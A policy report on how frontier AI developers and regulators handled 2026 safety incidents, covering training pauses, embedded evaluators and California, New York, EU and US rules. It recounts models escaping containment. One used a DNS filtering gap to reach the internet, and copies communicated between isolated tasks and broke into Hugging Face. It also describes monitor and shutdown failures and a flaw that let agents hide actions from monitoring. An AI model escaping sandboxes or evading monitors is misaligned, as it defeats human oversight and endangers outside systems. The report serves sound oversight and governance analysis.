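| A model's escape on 20 September | Training, evaluating and running the most capable models with tools | Until 1 October | Fixes, followed by more attack tests |

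Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its announcement that day listed the attack as one of two reasons for slowing down.

OpenAI paused only some of its training in August. Some Astra training already met the new security rules and continued. That is defensible if the danger lies in weak environments and the ones still in use are strong. But "OpenAI paused training" is a poor description of what happened, and judging a pause requires knowing which work stopped.

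### The second escape

Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, detectors read a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If the alert concerns an important security boundary, staff from the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

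On 20 September, an internal research model was working on a research question in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns web names into addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand.

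Detection was quick, but the stop took about five times as long as the August rule allowed. The automatic pause in OpenAI's later safety-case guidelines would not have helped, because someone had acknowledged the alert. The countdown to that pause should be turned off only when someone decides the alert is false, not when someone confirms having seen it.

OpenAI will not resume training the model. It plans to start over with more work on alignment, which is considerably more expensive than fixing the filter.

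### How training restarted

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that the agents found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. The communication between tasks resembles the messages that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

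One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The flaw could have let an attacker run code on other people's systems, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Brotli's programmers had corrected the mistake in February but had not released a new version. They had not known that it was a security problem, so a developer checking its software against a list of known flaws would not have found it.

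Using AI agents to attack the environment makes sense because it has to contain AI agents. But if the attacking agents share the faults of the model in training, they may not report every way out they find, so people or models from another developer should carry out some of the attacks too.

Training resumed on 1 October, but the public learned of this only on 23 October, so no outsider could have objected to the restart during those three weeks. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One of these could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it used, but they had not verified this.

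### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for them. It did say that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored. If a company devotes 10,000 chips to running models in training and tests, it needs about 2,000 more to monitor them. It still needs those extra chips after a pause ends, which gives a rival that skips the monitoring a lasting advantage.

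The time lost looks more modest. The main August pause lasted two weeks, and the September pause lasted at most 11 days, since the escape was on 20 September. Together they lasted at most 25 days, though some work stopped for longer. By mid-November OpenAI was arranging an outside assessment of its largest reinforcement learning run to date, which may be the one it held back in August.

Anthropic did not follow with a pause of its own. In August the company said that its safeguards prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It made this bold claim less than three weeks after disclosing that its own models had broken into three organisations' systems. However, Anthropic had frozen changes to its main training environments for about a month in April, so it is unclear whether it had disrupted its work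 less than OpenAI had.

### A standard that nobody else can read

OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". A forum post, *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, calls this exit condition completely circular, because the company sets the standard, designs safeguards to meet it, and then decides whether they do. The post accepts that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee reviews the result, but points out that outsiders will learn nothing even if the company follows this process perfectly, because OpenAI has never published the standard.

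The wording is also oddly lenient, because read literally it lets development resume once the company has *specified* the safeguards, even if it hasn't built them. In practice OpenAI was stricter than this and kept some of the work paused until that work had moved to the new environments.

The August announcements included parts of a standard, such as the 30-minute rule and the requirement that one broken safeguard must not by itself open a path to the internet, but they didn't set a pass mark. "More evidence of alignment" could mean a hundred clean test runs or a million. The post proposes publishing the criteria before the company decides whether a model has reached the threshold. This would take very little effort, and it would have made the October restart much easier to judge.

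### Four checks

Developers often answer doubts about any one check by saying they have several. Suppose a training plan must pass review by the training team, an internal safety group, a board committee and an outside evaluator, and each of these four checks misses 30% of serious faults (an invented figure).

If the checks fail independently, the chance that a fault gets past all four is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or 0.8%

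If four groups each miss 30% of serious faults, independently of one another, about 8 out of 1,000 faults would get past all four. But if all four groups only read the same test report, none of them can see a fault that the report doesn't show. They would then all miss the same 30%, and 300 faults would get through, as many as if only one group had checked.

Real checks are somewhere in between. Say that 20% of faults leave no trace in the shared report, and that each group independently overlooks one in eight of the rest. Each group then still misses 30% in total:

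0.20 + (0.80 × 0.125) = 0.30

All four together miss

0.20 + (0.80 × 0.125⁴) ≈ 0.20

A fifth reader of the same report would make almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining faults aren't in it. Now let the outside evaluator stop relying on the report and run its own tests, which still miss 30% of faults but miss them independently. The share that gets through is

0.30 × [0.20 + (0.80 × 0.125³)] ≈ 0.06

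Giving one evaluator its own evidence cuts the rate from 20% to 6%, even though that evaluator is no better at its job. The value of each layer of oversight a company describes therefore depends partly on where that layer gets its information. A board committee that sees only slides prepared by management is a weak check, however independent its members are.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators used to work mostly through an interface to a finished or nearly finished model, often shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, timing aside, this access isn't enough because many risks depend on the controls around a model as much as on the model itself. Someone testing through an interface can't see whether the company's monitors cover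 every run, or what staff do when an alert arrives.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. The evaluators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

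Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then went further in September by committing the company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did the same. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

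A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' internal workings).

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control during training, tests or internal use | Six people for four months; two public reports |
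| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date; a second assessment of its monitors is planned | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

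METR's assessment bears most directly on whether training should continue. Its staff can sample checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring alerts, so they can gather their own evidence and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed.

OpenAI's pilots fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI may be retreating from the pledge. He also notes that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. That doesn't make its research less useful, but Goodfire shouldn't count as a fourth independent check.

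### What independence requires

Under Anthropic's conditions, evaluators must have expertise in frontier models, hold no shares in the company they evaluate, and not depend on it financially or operationally. These are good conditions, but an evaluator can meet all of them and still be unable to find or publish anything important.

The first practical difficulty is access. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Charnock and colleagues suggest a better default, in which the evaluator gets whatever it asks for unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. OpenAI also approves each person Transluce sends. Some vetting is necessary, since a contractor's login exposed Mythos Preview in April, but a company could use the same power to keep out its sharpest critics.

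METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted its October assessment and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. This may be entirely true, but readers can't check it.

Transluce's agreement goes further and forbids it to publish any results about models that OpenAI only uses internally. Its public findings will therefore cover only released models, although the most serious incidents of 2026 came from internal tests and training. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will get the full findings, which is valuable because the committee will be better informed, but people outside won't see the results about internal models.

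Under its terms, Apollo can't publish something an OpenAI employee said in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip, but it could also keep out of the report what an evaluator learns by being in the office. Apollo can at least say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. In exchange, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

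Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that if evaluation findings carry little weight in decisions about development, the evaluations "may not amount to much". Charnock and colleagues propose continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter, a named senior employee who must respond, and a way to raise serious concerns with the board. If that fails, they would eventually want evaluators to be able to go to a government body.

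Transluce's published terms don't give it the power to stop a training run. That seems right for now, because an evaluator six weeks into the job might halt a run over a misunderstanding, and a veto would give the company a strong reason to choose lenient evaluators. But an evaluator who can't stop a run needs a quick way to reach someone who can, so the clause that lets Transluce take its concerns directly to the Safety and Security Committee may prove to be the most important in the agreement.

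Embedding has drawbacks for the company too. Visitors may see trade secrets or evidence of wrongdoing, and staff must take time to answer their questions. Charnock and colleagues point out that nuclear plants, banks and meat producers already accept inspectors on their premises. The comparison is encouraging, although those inspectors normally have legal authority.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, frontier AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge extended outside assessment to companies that had not promised it on their own. But it is much weaker than the promises Amodei and Altman had already made, because it sets no minimum for how long a partnership must last or how much access the evaluator must have.

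Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its November pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge of 12 September. He thinks the pilots plausibly satisfy the Accord. A shared minimum can raise standards at weaker companies, but it can also give a company that had promised more an easier commitment to meet.

Companies' own frameworks are just as loose, because they let each company decide when external evaluation is appropriate or feasible. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks provide for it "as appropriate", and that OpenAI's does so "when available and feasible".

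### People with a stake in the answer

All these arrangements leave the decision with people who gain from continuing development. Executives and many employees own shares, and a company that delays can lose customers to a rival. Investors add to the pressure. Axios, citing The Information, reported in August that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings about AI.

Some insiders have concluded that the companies can't be trusted with the decision. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk. Coxon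 and Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, were not obviously far apart on the size of the danger. They seem to have disagreed about whether a responsible person should keep building AI.

David Robinson saw many launches from the inside before he left OpenAI, so his departure is more informative about how the company makes decisions. He called its culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

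OpenAI's reply has support, since the company had voluntarily stopped valuable work twice in two months. A company that always put profit first would have patched the DNS filter and kept going. But both pauses came after its models had reached systems they were never meant to access. The August decision on Astra is better evidence for OpenAI, because the company acted on test results and Astra had not taken part in the attack.

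Resignations are limited evidence because they show only what some well-informed people believe, and people who leave over safety are unlikely to be representative of the staff. But the companies' replies come from people with more to lose by agreeing with the criticism. A review by an outsider with access to the records would be better evidence than either side's account.

Handing the whole decision to outsiders would create other problems, because they know less about the model and would be slower in an emergency than the engineer on duty. It would be better to let any engineer on duty stop a run immediately, without permission, but to require the agreement of someone who isn't responsible for the schedule before restarting after a serious alert.

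False alarms would delay development less than companies might fear. Ten needless two-hour stops in a 120-day training run would take up 20 of its 2,880 hours, or 0.7%. On 20 September, a quick stop would have set OpenAI back very little, and the company later paused its most capable models anyway.

### Rules for every developer

Even a company with excellent governance may hesitate to stop development if its rivals won't. This is the main reason both companies now ask for common rules.

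Amodei has long relied on what he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a good practice, he argues, it attracts recruits who care about it, and other companies copy the practice to compete for them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He admits that this strategy works best for the leading company, but that by staying in the lead Anthropic speeds up the whole field. He opposes a complete stop to development partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he now thinks setting an example isn't enough, and proposes laws covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

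OpenAI calls alignment a challenge for the whole field. It proposes making safety documentation compulsory for frontier training runs, which would keep a careful company from being the only one to bear the cost of paperwork and monitoring.

The companies could agree on a slower pace, and all the frontier developers have signed a letter on "pacing the frontier". But competitors who agree to produce less risk legal action under competition law. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down has helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A legal requirement would avoid this problem because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its rivals.

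Requests for regulation from market leaders deserve caution, because these companies can afford compliance teams that smaller rivals can't, and because they will try to shape the rules around what they already do. Limiting the rules to developers of the most capable models would solve much of the first problem. The second is harder to solve, since almost no one outside these companies has experience running frontier training safely. Embedded evaluators could also help here. After a year inside two or three developers, they would know which safeguards work and could advise a government independently.

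Companies that call for common rules can also use this as an excuse to put off acting until those rules exist. Amodei has tried to avoid this by having Anthropic take first steps voluntarily, including embedded evaluators and the 14-day trial of a delay before internal use. OpenAI's pauses were also voluntary. But a company can withdraw a voluntary measure whenever it becomes too expensive, as Anthropic showed when it weakened its pause commitment. Withdrawing would be much harder under the bills now before Congress, which would let the government block dangerous models.

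## What developers are bound to do and what they have done

How easily a company can drop a safety measure depends on whether the measure is a recommendation, a public commitment or a legal duty.

A recommendation is advice from outside the company, so a developer that ignores the Partnership on AI's guidance has broken no promise. A public commitment is a company's own statement of what it will do. Breaking it damages the company's reputation, but the company can usually rewrite it first, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. If a company fails to meet a legal duty, an authority can punish it.

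The same safety measure can be a recommendation, a developer's commitment, and a legal requirement. For example, the Partnership on AI recommends protecting model weights, Anthropic commits to a particular standard of protection, and California requires large developers to publish their protections and keep to them. A promise to a government, such as the White House Accord, is a commitment rather than a legal requirement unless a law backs it.

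| Practice | Status in December 2026 | When the nearest legal duty begins | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan for novel risks | Partly a duty in the EU; a commitment at best in the US | At release, though the assessment should reach back to pretraining | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Iterate responsibly | Recommendation and commitment; California requires only a published policy on reviewing safeguards | Before extensive internal use or release | California's Attorney General |
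| Assess upstream security | Duty for weights; mostly a recommendation for data and suppliers | During training in California; at release in the EU | Attorney General; AI Office |
| Write a pre-systems card | Recommendation only | None; the nearest duties are reports at release | Nobody |
| Set up risk management structures | Duty in California and the EU | At the start of a company's first frontier-scale training run in California; at release in the EU | Attorney General; AI Office |

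Article 52 of the EU's AI Act also requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's threshold for computing power. This duty can begin before training, since the developer may know that the model will pass the threshold while still planning the run.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It applies to any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or has started a run meant to exceed that (the full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a company can't avoid the law by splitting its training into smaller runs. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

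A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it tests for catastrophic abilities, protects unreleased weights, governs itself, and manages the risk from using its own models. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

SB 53 requires the company to follow its own framework but sets no minimum standard for these practices. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A company may weaken its framework, but it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

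This gives companies a reason to be vague. If a company commits to stop training when a model solves more than 35% of a set of hacking exercises, it can easily violate that commitment, but if it says only that it "may consider" stopping, a violation is almost impossible.

A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, so a company can start using a model internally and announce it between reports. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before its announcement. If a company reports every 13 weeks and starts using a model at a random point in that cycle, the chance that a report falls due during those six weeks is 6/13, or 46%, so the state would more likely learn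 about the model from the public announcement than from a report.

A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, and can include it in the system card. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments in the report and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate a model doesn't count as release, so a developer can let METR test a model without publishing a report. Giving Mythos Preview to selected organisations for their own security work presumably would count as release.

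Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if somebody dies or is hurt, so a developer might have nothing to report if a spy agency copied its frontier model.

No injuries have been reported from the attack on Hugging Face, but it might still qualify under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing for hacking, not deception, but lawyers could dispute whether the messages between copies were deceptive. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing the law, also concludes that California needs to ensure that the government receives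 enough information about serious incidents.

SB 53 protects employees who manage these risks if they report a danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone senior in the company. The protection doesn't cover conversations with journalists or outside safety organisations, so a researcher who wants to discuss a worry with METR, for example, still depends mainly on the employer's own rules.

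New York's RAISE Act will add a second enforcer from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 while objecting that it imposed broad obligations without enough detail, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The important difference is that New York's financial regulator can write further rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. In California, the agency that reviews the law's definitions can only recommend changes to the legislature. New York could therefore fix gaps in its rules much faster, provided its new office has enough staff to find them.

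### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU goes further than either state, because its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks, whatever their own policies say. These duties began in August 2025. The Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

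A separate, voluntary Code of Practice describes in detail how to comply with the Act. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) reports that most leading Western developers have signed it, but Meta has not. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to show its compliance in some other way.

METR wrote a model policy based mainly on the Code, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which gives an idea of what compliance could involve during development:

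- The developer begins assessing risk when pretraining starts.
- It runs quick tests each time the effective computing power doubles, which means three times during a tenfold increase.
- It tests again after each later stage of training, and before giving more teams access, adding new tools or using the model for significant internal operations.
- It makes a full assessment and writes a model report before release. For its most capable model on the market, it normally repeats the assessment at least every six months.
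- It protects the weights robustly, unless anyone can already download a more capable model.

The testing schedule is METR's own suggestion, and a developer could use a different one and still comply. The exception for weaker models is sensible, because a thief gains little from stealing a model that is worse than those available to download for free.

California requires public disclosure, while the EU requires disclosure to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A company can be more candid with a regulator, but outsiders then have to trust the regulator to read the disclosures carefully.

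The largest difference is in the penalties. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, while California's maximum fine is $1 million. For a company with $10 billion in yearly sales, the Commission's maximum is $300 million, or 11 days of sales, and California's is equal to 53 minutes of sales.

### Does the Act cover a model under test?

In October 2026 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the summer's incidents, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission's first requests to leading developers covered external evaluation, the monitoring of how models are used, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

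In early December the Commission said it was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

The companies have a serious defence in Article 2(8), which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

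An anonymous Commission official replied that the AI Office won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays both interviews, adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

Scannell has the better argument here. The exemption depends on when the activity takes place, and its wording doesn't end the exemption if the activity does harm. The virus comparison is a good reason to have a law about escapes, but it doesn't show that the AI Act is such a law. However, the Commission has stronger arguments, which depend on which model was involved.

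GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in the Hugging Face attack. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that GPT-5.6 debuted on 9 July. The copies were inside Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. If OpenAI released the model in Europe on the same day as elsewhere, the exemption had ended two days before the break-in.

OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the attack, so the date doesn't settle whether the duty to assess risks applied to it. But the Commission's guidelines, which METR's draft quotes, treat everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run as the same model, before and after release. It is unclear whether the research model came from the same run as a product on sale in Europe. If it did, the duty may already have applied.

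Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, works through a further argument, for models that employees use in their work:

1. A model needs tools, permissions and other software to be useful, so a company that uses one internally has normally built it into an AI system.
2. A company that makes the system available to its own staff in the EU has arguably put it into service.
3. According to Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

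The best counterargument is in the same recital, which excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service and that don't affect anyone's rights. This exclusion could cover a model that sorts a company's email, but it is much harder to apply to one that writes most of the code for the next commercial model. Pistillo considers the whole question open.

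The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. To interpret this exemption, Pistillo draws on EU chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than research aimed at making products. By analogy, a small model trained to study deception would be exempt, but a model for improving the company's training methods would not. Pistillo admits the analogy is imperfect, because some pure science is done on a huge scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider. Even so, an exemption read this way would hardly cover a test with an open path to the internet, because the conditions are not controlled.

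*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which gives the Commission another possible argument. The argument is weaker than it seems, because the Act uses that term for planned trials with human participants and official approval, and an accidental internet connection is not such a trial.

The Commission's case looks reasonable for models already on sale but weak for a model that a company only tests. If courts agreed, a developer could avoid EU duties by keeping its most dangerous model in-house. That would be a bad incentive, and EU legislators would do better to amend the exemption than to wait years for a judgment.

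### Washington's voluntary arrangements

In the United States, no federal law sets safety duties specifically for developing frontier models, and the government relies mainly on agreements with developers. On 5 May 2026, NIST announced that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements with CAISI's predecessor.

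CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, and the agreements allow work in classified settings. Government experts can therefore examine dangerous abilities that outsiders never see. The announcement describes testing, research and feedback, but doesn't mention any power to stop a release or a training run.

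An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for early government access. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* describes the scheme as giving access 30 days before release. Forlini gives the wording as "up to 30 days", which would let a company hand over its model the day before launch. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing. Representative Don Beyer objected that companies can still release powerful models without meaningful review, and that the order gives no clear guidance on what to do once somebody finds a threat.

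The details of the scheme are secret. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft reviewed a draft in Washington on 4 August, and the White House had no plans to publish it. There are good reasons to classify the hacking tests, but it is much harder to see why the public shouldn't know which models qualify, how long a review lasts and which companies have agreed to take part. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its commitment.

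The word "voluntary" is also slightly misleading. In June the government put export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with Anthropic on stronger security before the models became available again. Rival companies that saw this have good reason to accept a review they could legally refuse. But export controls are a poor substitute for rules on development, because they limit who can receive a model, not how its developer trains or tests it.

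Congress could turn some of these arrangements into duties. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would affect development most. It would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

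### Scoring the companies

Two studies from 2025 provide the most systematic evidence on how companies behave. One scored what companies promise, and the other looked for signs that they had kept their promises.

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers. Its paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, uses 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supports each of its 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

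Low marks are unsurprising when the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. It is fairer to compare each company with the best of what all twelve already do. A developer that adopted the best practice among them on every criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
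| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored near zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks, the first of the Partnership on AI's five practices. The gap is widest in governance, where seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Governance should also be the easiest area to improve, because companies can appoint an auditor without new scientific research.

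Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined eight commitments that 16 companies had made to the White House, nearly all of them in 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

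Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure seems to be right, because three companies met two of the three indicators and the other two that scored any points must have met one each. That is 8 out of a possible 48, or about 17%.

Some of the scores can mislead. Several companies hardly develop models of their own, so for them a zero for protecting weights means little. The average score for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, largely because companies that make neither automatically got full marks.

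Neither study appears to have a 2026 update, although several companies have since issued new frameworks. The newer evidence is more scattered. In October, for example, the Commission's scientific advisers said that leading developers were building more powerful models with inadequate safety and security practices, and worried that many incidents go unreported.

### What public documents leave out

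Both studies relied on what companies publish, so they can't distinguish a company that does nothing from one that acts but doesn't disclose it. Wang and colleagues note that most of the White House commitments didn't include a promise to publish evidence.

A company can also have good documents and poor practice. OpenAI got the top score in the study of the White House commitments, including the point for testing its own models for dangerous abilities. That point was a yes-or-no mark that covered only whether the company did the testing, not whether the test environment was sealed. About a year and a half after the period the study covers, OpenAI's models escaped from one of these tests and broke into Hugging Face.

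The scores also don't measure whether a commitment changed what a company did. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report what they did differently because of a commitment, since they may have planned to do the same things anyway. The companies that signed first scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for those that signed two months later. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' practices already suited the commitments.

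Settling these questions requires reading internal records, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. They found a gap in monitoring that scoring public documents would not have revealed.

### Guidance or law

The best argument for voluntary guidance is that it can be issued quickly. The Partnership on AI published its five practices in October 2023, almost three years before the Commission could fine anyone for neglecting similar ones. Guidance can also go further than the law, and no law yet requires a pre-systems card. It can also be revised as people learn. OpenAI expects to keep revising its guidelines on safety cases, and it would be unfortunate if a statute had fixed the first version in place.

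But guidance stays current only if somebody updates it, and the Partnership on AI hasn't done so for the five practices. Guidance also lets careless companies avoid costs that a careful rival bears, such as the cost of OpenAI's monitoring, whereas a law can impose those costs on all of them.

Law can also give someone the right to check developers' claims. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53's approach as "trust but verify", meaning that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify the claims. So far California relies much more on trust than on verification. The state receives summaries and incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no right to inspect a company's systems or logs, and doesn't require an outside audit.

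Penalties are the weakest part of the case for California's current law, because $1 million is trivial to a frontier developer. The ban on materially misleading statements about safety may matter more, because it gives a company's lawyers a reason to check its safety claims before it publishes them.

Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory rules work better. Events in 2026 haven't settled the question. SB 53 was already law when the summer's incidents happened and didn't prevent them, but the companies published long accounts of what went wrong, apparently without any law requiring that much detail.

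The most sensible division is to legislate for duties that won't go out of date, such as reporting a stolen model or letting an inspector read monitoring logs, and leave techniques to guidance. How often to test a checkpoint belongs in guidance because it depends on current training methods. California could start by counting theft of model weights as a critical incident even when nobody is killed or hurt. It could then require large developers to file a short pre-systems card confidentially before each major training run.
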